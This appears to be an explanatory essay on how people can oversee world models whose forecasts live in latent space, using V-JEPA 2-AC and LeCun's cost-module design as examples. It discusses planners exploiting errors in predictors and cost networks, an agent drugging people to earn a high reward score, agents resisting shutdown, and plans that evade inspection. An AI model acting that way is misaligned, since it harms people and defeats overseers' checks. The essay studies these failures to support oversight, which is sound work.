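# Overseeing predictors whose forecasts cannot be rendered into human-checkable observations

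## What is a forecast made only in a latent space?

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to the actions of a robot or a software agent. Some world models output their predictions as video, which a person can watch and later compare with what happened. Others produce only latent forecasts, which are arrays of numbers in a latent space, the space of learned vectors in which the model represents its inputs. No engineer chose what the individual numbers stand for, and nothing in the model turns them into a picture, a sensor reading or a sentence. Software can use a latent forecast to control a robot arm, but a person can't compare the forecast directly with what happens. Overseers therefore need another way to establish what the model's forecasts imply and whether they are right.

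Much of the work on latent forecasts comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data by predicting the hidden parts from the visible ones. The best-known family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, reduce its variants to two requirements. The model must predict the encoding of one view of the data from the encoding of another (such as two crops of a photograph or two moments of a video), and the encodings must not become degenerate. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the idea to still images. Meta then extended it to video and, in 2025, to a robot arm. The robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), is the running example here.

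### The encoder and the predictor

V-JEPA 2-AC consists of two networks. One of them, the encoder, turns an observation into a latent state, an array that represents one moment of the world. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) gave the encoder about a billion parameters and trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. For robot control, the encoder takes one camera frame of 256 by 256 pixels, divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and returns 1,408 numbers for each patch. One latent state is therefore a 16 by 16 by 1,408 array, or about 360,000 numbers. The frame contains only about 197,000 numbers (three color values per pixel), so the latent state is larger than the frame, and its abstractness can't be a result of small size.

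The predictor, a network of about 300 million parameters, computes the next latent state from the past ones, the robot's actions and the position of its gripper. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opens or closes. The training video runs at four frames per second, so one forecast in training reaches a quarter of a second ahead. To forecast further ahead, the software repeatedly feeds the latest forecast back into the predictor with the next action, producing a chain of latent forecasts called a rollout.

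Assran and colleagues trained the system in two stages. The first stage teaches the encoder by hiding parts of a video and minimizing this quantity:

loss = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches removed. E is the encoder, so E(x) is the encoding of the visible patches. Δ is a learned marker that gives the locations of the missing patches, and P is a predictor that fills in their encodings. The target is Ē(y), the encoding of the complete clip by a second copy of the encoder, called the target encoder. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as a constant and adjusts only E, P and Δ to bring the prediction closer to it. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences, which training computes only over the missing patches.

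Pixels enter this formula only as input. The model has to match the output of another learned network rather than reproduce any pixels, and that creates a loophole.

### Collapse

If the encoder maps every clip to the same array, the predictor can reduce the loss to zero by always outputting that array, and the model learns nothing. This failure is called collapse. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish complete collapse, where all inputs receive nearly identical encodings, from dimensional collapse, where the encodings fill only a low-dimensional part of the latent space and some differences between inputs are lost. A model that has to reconstruct its input is much less prone to collapse, because it can't recover different images from the same encoding.

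V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient and on a target encoder that changes slowly. After each training step, the weights of Ē move 0.075 percent of the way toward those of E (an averaging coefficient of 0.99925). The encoder therefore can't lower its loss by pulling the target with it toward a constant. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, but in practice training doesn't usually produce one. It is less clear why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimize any well-defined objective.

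LeWorldModel, the small model that Maes and colleagues built, takes a different route. Its encoder (about 5 million parameters) turns each frame into a single vector instead of a grid, and its predictor (about 10 million) computes the next vector from the recent ones and an action. Both networks learn together from raw pixels, with no stop-gradient and no slow copy. The loss has two terms:

loss = ‖ ẑ − z ‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

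The first term is the squared distance between the forecast ẑ and the encoding z of the next frame. The second term, SIGReg from *LeJEPA*, measures how far a batch of encodings Z departs from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The weight λ is 0.1. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether each one-dimensional projection looks like a standard bell curve. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. A constant encoder gives every frame the same encoding, so each projection is a spike and SIGReg penalizes it heavily.

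That theorem concerns all directions and whole distributions, while training uses finite batches. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 vectors in a 64-dimensional space, confined them to 48 dimensions, and optimized them to pass SIGReg's test. All of them passed, with better scores than real Gaussian samples. With only 32 dimensions, 90 percent still passed. Testing more random directions did not help, but using larger batches did. These batches were made to fool the test, and ordinary training need not produce batches like them. But Das and Chaudhari also measured encoders trained with SIGReg and found that their effective number of dimensions was far below the nominal number throughout training. So the regularizer rules out complete collapse but allows partial collapse. This matters for oversight because a forecast cannot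 represent a distinction that the encoder no longer makes.

Balestriero and LeCun chose a Gaussian target because they proved it best for simple models that later extract facts from the latent states, when nobody knows in advance which facts will be needed. Das and Chaudhari also dispute this choice, arguing that the result holds only for the worst case over all conceivable tasks, and that natural tasks have structure that uneven encodings can exploit.

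The second stage of V-JEPA 2-AC's training avoids collapse by freezing the encoder. Assran and colleagues discarded the first predictor and trained a new one on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset of people remotely operating a Franka robot arm. The clips include failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for task, success or reward. The loss compares each one-step forecast with the encoding of the frame that followed, then adds the same comparison for a two-step rollout. Because the frozen encoder keeps the targets fixed, a constant output no longer gives a low loss. The forecasts still lack any information the encoder has lost.

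### Planning without pictures

To make the arm do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then runs a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into one latent state and the goal photograph into another.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random, and the predictor computes a latent forecast for each.
3. The planner scores every candidate by the distance between its forecast and the latent state of the goal, again as a sum of absolute differences.
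4. It keeps the ten best candidates, shifts the random sampling toward them and draws again, for ten rounds in all. (This search procedure is the cross-entropy method.)
5. The arm executes the chosen action, the camera takes a new frame, and the loop starts over.

The method can also plan sequences of several actions. The planner then compares the end of each rollout with the goal, and the arm executes only the first action before the planner plans again. In the robot experiments, Assran and colleagues looked just one action ahead. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner used these as goals in turn, for four, ten and four steps. A person had therefore already chosen the intermediate stages of the task.

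Ten rounds of 800 candidates produce 8,000 latent forecasts per action, or about 144,000 for an 18-step pick-and-place attempt. None of these forecasts is rendered as an image, so the only images in the loop are the camera frames and the goal photographs.

The distance in the third step may be misleading because it adds up differences over all 256 patches. *ForeSay* (2026) points out that an object covering only a few patches contributes little to the total. When the arm disturbs something on the table, it is unclear whether the forecasts missed the disturbance or captured it with little effect on the distance. If the forecasts were video, a person could look for the disturbance in them.

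Success at the task also doesn't show that each forecast was accurate. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 centimeters along one axis, but the model's best-scoring move was about 5. The arm still came within 4 centimeters of its goal in all three plotted reaching tests because it replanned from a new frame after every move. Replanning is good engineering, but it also hides errors in individual forecasts.

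### The case for leaving pixels out

Assran and colleagues argue for predicting in a latent space because a model that generates pixels must predict every detail of a scene, including unpredictable ones such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field or every leaf on a tree. A JEPA can leave such details out of its encodings and still represent what is often predictable, such as the path of a moving object. Training favors leaving them out, since unpredictable content only raises the loss. This also makes the forecasts hard to check, because training determines what is left out and produces no list of it.

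The researchers tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that outputs actions directly from images. In the second laboratory only, they also compared it with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of robot actions.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
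|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reports a range of 65 to 80 percent on pick-and-place, which comes from the last two rows. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 49 to 94 percent. The gap between eight in ten and none in ten is too large to be luck, but the advantage did not hold for grasping a box, where the results were tied.

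The difference in speed is clearer. On a single graphics card, choosing one action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites this as a roughly fifteenfold advantage. The gap per forecast is larger, because Cosmos had time to evaluate only 80 candidates per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC. A Cosmos forecast therefore took about 0.3 seconds, and a latent forecast about 2 milliseconds.

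The experiment is good evidence that planning on latent forecasts is practical and takes little compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out pixels. The Cosmos model had 7 billion parameters, many times more than the predictor it was compared with, and its search considered a tenth as many candidates, which may account for some of the failures. Cosmos also generates video through a compressed latent space of its own, and the planner scored its predictions in that space.

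Assran and colleagues also report two weaknesses that get worse as a rollout gets longer. Accuracy falls because each step starts from the previous forecast and inherits its errors, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Together, these weaknesses explain the short horizon and the intermediate photographs.

The other weakness is sensitivity to camera position. The robot's base is often out of the frame, so the image alone doesn't show which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, and kept it. To measure the problem afterward, they placed the camera at various angles around the table, between roughly 35 and 85 degrees from the robot's base. At each position, they had the arm make 200 small random moves and compared every real move with the one the model inferred from the frames before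 and after it. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the real ones, by an amount that grew almost linearly with the camera angle. The average error was about 1.6 centimeters on moves of about 5 centimeters. A forecast with this fault looks like any other array of numbers, so the researchers needed known movements of a real arm to detect it.

### When a picture would help, and when it would not

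Latent forecasts differ in how close they stand to something a person could look at.

Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents, is the easy case. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents learn complex behavior entirely inside latent rollouts. But Dreamer trains a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images, along with the rest of the model. The loss penalizes latent states from which the decoder cannot rebuild the scene, so each latent state the agent practices on has an intended image that a person can view.

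V-JEPA 2-AC had no decoder during training. Assran and colleagues fitted one afterward to illustrate some rollouts, but the planner never used it. Nothing in the model's training required its latent states to be decodable into images. The states still contain much visible content. A probe, which is a small model trained to read labels from frozen latent states, identifies the right action in 77.3 percent of clips on a standard motion test. But a decoder fitted afterward can draw only on what the encoder happened to keep.

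Some forecasts have important content that no picture would show. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, predicts only the quantities that planning needs, such as how good a position is, and even a perfect drawing of the board would omit these. The same can happen with physical objects. A closed box looks the same full or empty, but if a model has processed the frames in which someone filled it, its latent state may differ from the state for an empty box even though both decode to the same image. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, defines a latent state as a summary of the whole history of observations and actions, so the state can reflect that the box was filled. The difficulty depends more on what is forecast than on the type of model. A single forecast about a robot's grip might include both the position of the cup, which a decoder could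 draw, and how firmly the fingers hold it, which it could not.

Kim arranges world models along a spectrum, from those that reconstruct pixels to those that keep only what bears on a task. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel fall in the middle, and MuZero falls toward the task-focused end. Kim concludes that a latent state is better when it preserves what its function requires and discards what interferes, not simply when it preserves more information. This seems right as advice for building agents, but it is less reassuring for oversight. A safety question may depend on a detail that has no bearing on the robot's task, and a model at the task-focused end is likely to discard that detail.

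### Use in late 2026

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents Meta's much larger successor to V-JEPA 2-AC. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and runs on a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The training data cover 12 kinds of robot and about 15,000 hours of video. On a real Franka arm, the model succeeded in 67 percent of grasping attempts, 50 percent of lifts and 27 percent of pick-and-place attempts. The pick-and-place figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but RoboJEPA received only one photograph of the final state and no intermediate ones. Planning takes several seconds on multiple graphics cards, so the model cannot yet control a robot in real time. Zholus and colleagues also trained a decoder, but only to visualize the rollouts.

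Other groups build on the same parts. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2-AC as its main base, with the predictor retrained for simulated scenes because the published one was trained on data from different cameras and surroundings. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) puts a frozen V-JEPA encoder inside a policy that also takes language instructions. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a latent predictor and a policy together and tests them in simulation and on physical robots. There is also commercial interest. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI.

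Latent prediction is still one of several approaches. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes some robots that plan toward the latent state of a goal image and others that generate images of the future and derive their actions from those images. Many comparisons between latent world models still rely on simple benchmark tasks. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) names three that recur: pushing a T-shaped block into place, getting past a wall, and steering a point through a maze.

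## What has to be checked before such a forecast can be trusted?

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup across a table and set it down near the edge. The predictor computes a latent forecast for one candidate action, and a decoder turns it into a picture for the person in charge. The picture shows the cup standing on the table, but when the arm carries out the action, the cup ends up on the floor. At least four faults could explain this, and all of them look the same on the person's screen.

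The encoder may have represented the scene incorrectly. If the cup was two centimeters from the edge but the encoder produced the latent state of a cup five centimeters away, the predictor would start from the wrong position even if it worked correctly. The encoder may also have left something out. *Meta AI's Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes two ways in which a JEPA handles uncertainty. It drops information that is hard to predict, and it varies an extra variable to produce a range of plausible forecasts. Whether a brimming cup will spill is hard to predict, so an encoder might drop the level of the liquid.

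The predictor may have got the dynamics wrong. If cups in the training videos nearly always stay where the arm releases them, the predictor may forecast that a cup overhanging the edge will stay there too.

The decoder may have mistranslated a correct forecast. In that case, the array represented a falling cup, but the decoder drew a standing one because it had been trained mostly on frames of standing cups. The planner never uses the picture, and it may still choose this action because the cup adds little to the measured distance from the goal.

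The cameras may also never have recorded the relevant fact. For example, the table may have a folding leaf that nobody latched, and no frame shows the latch. The encoder, predictor and decoder may then all have done as well as the recordings allowed.

| Fault | A check that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Move the cup by measured amounts and test whether the latent state changes accordingly |
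| Predictor | Carry out the action and compare the forecast with the encoding of the result |
| Translation | Film real falls, encode the frames and see whether the decoder draws falls |
| Cameras | Inspect the latch by hand, or add a sensor to it |

The encoder should be checked first, because if it can't distinguish safe positions from unsafe ones, a wrong forecast can match the encoding of the result perfectly. The decoder check is also incomplete, since a latent forecast may not resemble the encoding of any real frame.

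Faults from different sources can also be hard to tell apart. V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position because the frames often don't show the robot's base, though the sensitivity looks like a fault in the predictor.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that proposed the JEPA, lists related reasons why a model can't settle on one outcome. The world may be random, the latent state may lack information about it, or the model may be inaccurate because of limited data, capacity or computing time. The list understandably omits translation faults, since LeCun's agent can act without a person reading the forecast. Randomness complicates any check. A cup balanced on the edge could go either way, so a forecast of a single outcome can be wrong even when every component works.

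### From array to picture, and from picture to fact

Overseers need one translation from the latent state to an observation, meaning what a camera would record, and another from that observation to what is true, such as whether the cup is standing safely. People usually do the second so quickly that they don't notice it as a separate step.

Suppose that the decoder is perfect, and each of its pictures matches the later camera frame pixel for pixel. One picture shows the gripper blocking the view of the spot where the cup should be. The cup may be standing behind the gripper, or it may have fallen off the far side of the table. Call these two situations w₁ and w₂, and write o(w) for the frame that the camera records in situation w. Since o(w₁) = o(w₂), any rule f that judges the cup's safety from the frame must return the same answer in both:

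f(o(w₁)) = f(o(w₂))

The rule is therefore wrong in one of them. A sharper picture or a more attentive viewer makes no difference. A long record of accurate pictures doesn't help either, because comparing pictures with later frames tests only the first translation. To test the second translation, somebody has to establish the fact another way, such as by walking around the table.

The latent state may contain information that the picture lacks, as with the closed box that someone filled earlier, if previous frames showed the cup beginning to slip, for example. This is a reason to train a model to answer questions directly from the latent state. But that model might learn to be a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe, instead of a direct translator, which reports what the state implies about the world.

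### Why planning raises the stakes

A wrong forecast does limited harm if nobody acts on it. But a planner compares many forecasts and acts on the most attractive one, which can be attractive because it is wrong.

Suppose a planner considers 800 candidate actions for moving the cup, the number that V-JEPA 2-AC's planner draws in each round. The 40 fastest cut across the corner of the table, and all of them would knock the cup to the floor. The predictor misses the fall in two of these cases and forecasts the other 798 actions correctly, so it is right 99.75 percent of the time. The planner rejects the 38 actions with a forecast fall and picks the fastest of the remaining 762. That action is one of the two missed falls, so the planner drops the cup every time, whereas a random pick from the 762 would drop it about once in 381 tries.

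Improving the predictor helps less than one might expect. If it misses each fall independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 40 dangerous actions gets through is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰. That is 87 percent when p is 5 percent, 33 percent when p is 1 percent, and 4 percent when p is 0.1 percent. Real errors are correlated, since similar actions tend to produce similar mistakes. Correlation lowers the chance of finding any error, but an error that does exist covers a group of neighboring actions, and a search that resamples around its best candidates will move toward that group.

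Small errors have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that the candidates would leave the cup 20 centimeters from its goal on average, with a standard deviation of 4 centimeters, and that the forecasts have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Both follow a bell curve. The best-looking of 800 candidates then has a forecast distance of about 5.8 centimeters, while its real distance averages about 8.6. The share of its apparent advantage that comes from error is

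σ²(error) / (σ²(error) + σ²(true)) = 4 / (4 + 16) = 1/5

Searching is well worth it here, even though the chosen action is worse than predicted, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Because of this effect, a model's average accuracy on randomly chosen actions is weak evidence of its accuracy on the actions a planner selects. Overseers have to test the selected actions. Replanning from a new camera frame can correct a reach that falls three centimeters short, but it can't reverse damage such as a broken cup.

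### LeCun's proposal

LeCun's 2022 paper makes this kind of search the basis of an agent's behavior, and it puts safety into the function that the search minimizes. A cost module takes a latent state s, either current or predicted, and returns a single number that LeCun calls energy, a measure of the agent's "discomfort":

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The terms ICᵢ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write in advance and the agent can't change. For a robot, LeCun suggests measurements of excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery, and also social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. The terms TCⱼ make up the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task. To plan, the agent computes a rollout for a proposed series of actions, adds up C over the predicted states, and changes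 the actions until the total is low.

LeCun argues that an objective is easier to engineer than a list of behaviors and holds up better when conditions change. He also argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. The critic, however, learns from stored pairs of a state and a later intrinsic cost. The world model may have only imagined some of those states, so its forecasting errors can end up in the critic as well.

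The design is attractive for oversight because every action has to pass an explicit test, but the test is applied to a latent state. A force sensor measures the current force in newtons, but to get the force two seconds from now, a cost term has to extract it from a predicted array. Each safety term therefore contains its own translation, which can go wrong in the same ways as the decoder that misdrew the cup. Even if the formula stays the same, its meaning can change if the encoder keeps learning, because the same numbers can come to represent a different scene. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids that particular problem by freezing its encoder.

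### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. Part of his objection concerns drives that LeCun names, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent with almost any strong goal, including these drives, has reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources. Kind motives would have to outweigh these drives, and LeCun's paper describes those motives in only a few phrases.

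Byrnes fills in the missing details to see what could go wrong. People watch video from the robot and score how happy the humans in it appear. Engineers train a network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. The network has to score situations far from anything in its training data, and the critic has to predict its scores for plans that nobody has tried. As an example of a failure, Byrnes describes an agent that straps people into beds and gives them opioids until they thank it, a scene the network might rate very highly.

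The search makes this worse than an ordinary failure to generalize. The planner looks for low-cost states, so in effect it also looks for states whose cost the network underestimates. LeCun's preferred method follows the gradient of the cost back through the network to the actions. Researchers use a similar method to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to make a network fail. The search over 800 candidate actions for the cup exploited errors in the predictor. Here the planner would exploit errors in the cost network even if every forecast were correct.

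Some replies correct the reconstruction, noting that LeCun's cost module takes latent states as input, not video frames. This may help if the latent states represent people's feelings better than pixels do, but it makes the labeling harder, because people would have to score arrays that they can't read. Separate networks might help by translating the states into text. Others reply that Byrnes has shown only that the objective was badly chosen. A better one might be based on how people today, properly informed and free of manipulation, would judge the outcome. Byrnes agrees that the proposal is easy to improve, but denies that any known version gives strong reason to expect a safe agent.

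The strong form of the objection concerns agents that can invent technology and choose among plans unlike anything in their training. A tabletop robot arm has far fewer options, and engineers can write a reasonable cost function for a cup falling off the table. But that function must still detect the fall in predicted states, including the odd ones that a search turns up.

### Is a planner easier to read than a policy?

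*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay written soon after LeCun's paper, argues that an explicit planner is much easier to interpret than a policy network, which maps observations directly to actions and has nothing in it labeled as a forecast or a goal. The planner chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost state. Overseers who understand the latent states can therefore see what the agent plans to do and check the plan for catastrophic states before the agent acts.

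The argument depends on understanding the latent states. One reply to the essay describes the system as a pile of learned vectors like any other network, with a cost function whose meaning may be unclear in the model's own terms. Another says that interpretation looks extraordinarily hard in this design and would be even harder in others. The essay also warns that if the parts are trained together, the world model or the configurator might learn to steer the agent's behavior instead of keeping to its role. Byrnes is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model.

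Explicit planning seems to help, mainly because overseers know where to look. They can record the forecast behind each action and test it against the result, which they can't do with a policy network. But checking plans in advance is less reliable if the planner can submit a new plan after every rejection, because the search then selects for plans that pass the check. If the check misses one bad plan in a hundred, it will let one through after a hundred independent attempts on average.

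LeCun's design also includes a mode without planning. Because search is slow, the agent can train a policy network to imitate the actions that planning produced, and then act from that network alone. In this mode it doesn't use the world model or the cost, so there is no forecast to inspect, and the safety terms affect its actions only through what the policy learned from earlier plans.

### LeCun and AMI Labs in 2025 and 2026

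LeCun has kept to the proposal. *Language Log's AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk from February 2025 in which he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", not by fine-tuning. That August, he responded to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems need something like maternal instincts. According to *TechSpot's Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, along with many simpler ones. *The Decoder's Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives one of the simpler rules, that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers could test that rule with a tape measure and a stopwatch, but no comparable measurement exists for empathy.

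AMI Labs has adopted the same approach, stating on its website that its world models let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". The diagrams in LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown University attach guardrail costs to the predicted states along a rollout and a task cost to the final one. The slides include no formula for any guardrail and no test of one. V-JEPA 2-AC, the closest thing to a working example, planned using only the distance to its goal photograph.

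In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. This would help with the selection effect, because a planner could mark down attractive forecasts that are also doubtful. LeCun proposes it for a different purpose, curiosity, in which the agent tries the uncertain action, observes the result and corrects its model. That is a good way to learn when mistakes do little harm, such as dropping an empty cup on a soft floor.

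In public, LeCun treats safety as ordinary engineering. The Korean article *AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026) reports his view that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. Aircraft engineers, however, can predict the load on a wing and then measure it in the same units. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling recent incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable" and blaming badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents. A well-built sandbox works without anyone reading the agent's forecasts. The equivalent for the cup would be a raised rim around the table, which stops a sliding cup whatever the model predicted. A guardrail cost can prevent the slide only if the forecast includes the slide and the cost term detects it.

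## Can a decoder show people what the model expects?

The most direct way to make a latent forecast readable is to train a decoder that draws it. Overseers can do this after the world model is finished, even if its developers never meant anyone to look at the forecasts. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and the predictor, so that training the decoder can't change the forecasts.
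2. Encode a large number of real frames, and train the decoder to turn each latent state back into the frame it came from.
3. Run the predictor and apply the decoder to its forecasts.

The third step is the weak one because the decoder is trained only on encodings of real frames but then has to turn another network's forecasts into images. If a forecast differs from every real encoding, the decoder will still produce an image, but nothing in its training determines what that image will show.

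Assran and colleagues followed this procedure for V-JEPA 2-AC, training a decoder for 150,000 steps on frames from the Droid robot videos. The decoder generates each frame separately, without random sampling, and was trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the real frame. They kept the design simple to make the decoder more useful for interpreting rollouts. A decoder that processed several frames together might produce better-looking video, but it could also smooth over a sudden jump in the forecast.

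### Average pictures and sampled pictures

When a latent state leaves something open, the decoder's training loss determines what appears in the picture. Suppose that a latent state z represents the table and the robot arm but omits whether a cup is present. Among the training frames with this latent state, the odds are nine to one that there is a cup, always in the same place. Take one pixel in that place, with a brightness of 1 if it shows the cup and 0 if it shows the bare table. If the decoder outputs the value d, its expected squared error is

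0.9 (1 − d)² + 0.1 d²

which is smallest at d = 0.9. The same reasoning applies to every pixel, so the ideal picture under squared error is the average of all the frames consistent with the latent state:

D(z) = E[x | z]

In this case, the average is a slightly faint cup with a little of the table showing through, a scene that no camera could record. If the odds were reversed, the cup would appear at 10 percent strength, and a viewer could easily miss it. If the cup's position also varied, the average would smear it. This is one reason pictures from squared-error decoders tend to be blurry.

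A diffusion decoder starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the latent state, so each run produces a different sharp image. An ideal diffusion decoder would draw a cup in 90 percent of samples and a bare table in the rest. Each image looks like a photograph, and a person who sees only one will probably see a cup, with no sign that the latent state contains no information about the cup. Five samples will all show a cup 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the bare table at least once.

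In this example, the share of samples with a cup comes from the decoder's training frames, but people could also easily misread it as the world model's own probability. If the researchers had trained the decoder in a laboratory where half the tables were bare, only half the samples would show a cup, even though the forecast would be the same. The strength of the faint cup under squared error depends on the training frames in the same way.

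Uncertainty can be lost before the forecast reaches the decoder. LeWorldModel's predictor minimizes a squared distance, so if a cup might stand or fall, its ideal forecast is the average of the two encodings, which may not be the encoding of any real scene. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor minimizes absolute differences, so its ideal forecast is the median of each number in the encoding. If the cup stays standing in nine futures out of ten, that forecast is the encoding of a standing cup. Even a perfect decoder would then draw a solid cup, and the picture would not show the one-in-ten risk of a fall.

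### Decoded rollouts from V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran and colleagues show how the rollouts look with three rows of pictures from one stretch of real robot motion. The top row contains the camera frames. The middle row contains the pictures the decoder produces from those frames' encodings. The bottom row contains a decoded rollout, computed from the first frame and the actions the arm actually took.

In the rollout, the arm moves, the shelf and background stay still, and the cup travels with the closed gripper. By the last frame, the cup is slightly lower than in reality, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating over the rollout. The middle row makes this reading possible, because a decoder that tended to draw cups too low would do so there too. The background in the middle row is also blurry, which they attribute partly to the decoder's small capacity.

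Assran and colleagues then ran the predictor twice with the same arm movements, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. The decoded cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when the gripper was open. They interpret this as a sign that the predictor has a reasonable grasp of intuitive physics.

This comparison is more informative than a single picture because the two rollouts differ only in the gripper. But the decoder could still account for some of the difference between the pictures. If closed grippers in the training videos usually hold something, the decoder may have learned to draw an object between closed fingers even when the forecast contains none. A third rollout in which the gripper closes on empty air could test this. If the decoder still drew a cup, the cup in the first rollout would be much weaker evidence.

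These example pictures show that the model can forecast a carried cup, but not how often it does so correctly, or whether it does so for the unusual actions a planner's search may favor.

### Comparing many samples

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) use a decoder called RCDM ("representation-conditional diffusion model") to generate many images from one latent state. They interpret features that all the images share as information in the latent state, and features that vary as details the decoder filled in.

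Bordes and colleagues used this method to show that self-supervised image encoders can keep information that researchers often assumed was lost. Training encourages many of these encoders to ignore certain changes to a photograph, such as a change of scale or the removal of color. Yet samples drawn from the main network's output agreed on scale and on whether the image was in color. The information was missing only after the projector, a small network that sits on top during training and that researchers usually discard afterward. Consistent with this, a separate test found that simple classifiers trained on the main network's output were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the projector's.

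*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* applied RCDM to forecasts. The researchers froze the model, averaged the predictor's output for a hidden part of a photograph, and trained the decoder to generate images from that average. Images generated from the same average showed the same kind of object part, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, in the same pose, while the background and fine details varied.

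The rule for reading the samples can fail in both directions. If every frame in the decoder's training data shows the same shelf, every sample will contain the shelf, whether or not the latent state represents it. A feature may also vary across samples even though the encoding contains it, because RCDM compresses the encoding from 2,048 numbers to 512 before using it and may lose the feature in that step. Samples are therefore most informative about features that varied in the training data and that the decoder has been shown to draw.

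Bordes and colleagues also checked their pictures by encoding them again and comparing each encoding with those of 50,000 real photographs. The original photograph was almost always the nearest, with an average rank of 1.00 for one encoder and 1.01 for another.

Overseers could apply the same test to a forecast before the robot acts, because it doesn't require knowing what will happen. They would decode the forecast into a picture, encode that picture, and measure how far the new encoding is from the forecast. They would then compare this gap with gaps already measured for real frames. An unusually large gap is a good reason to distrust the picture, because it means either that the decoder rendered the forecast badly or that the forecast resembles no real scene.

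A small gap is less informative. In the cup example, pictures with and without the cup have the same encoding, so both pass the test, and at least one is wrong. Overseers should also avoid training the decoder on this test, since it could learn to produce images that encode correctly but mislead people.

### Objects that only the decoder adds

A study at NVIDIA provides a real example of a misleading object. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model called LeWAM in simulation (Balestriero's LeWAM is a separate model). They added moving distractors that had no effect on the task. In the robot-arm scenes, the distractors were two wobbling gray boxes, larger than the objects the arm had to handle. In PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, they were a moving dot and a sliding bar.

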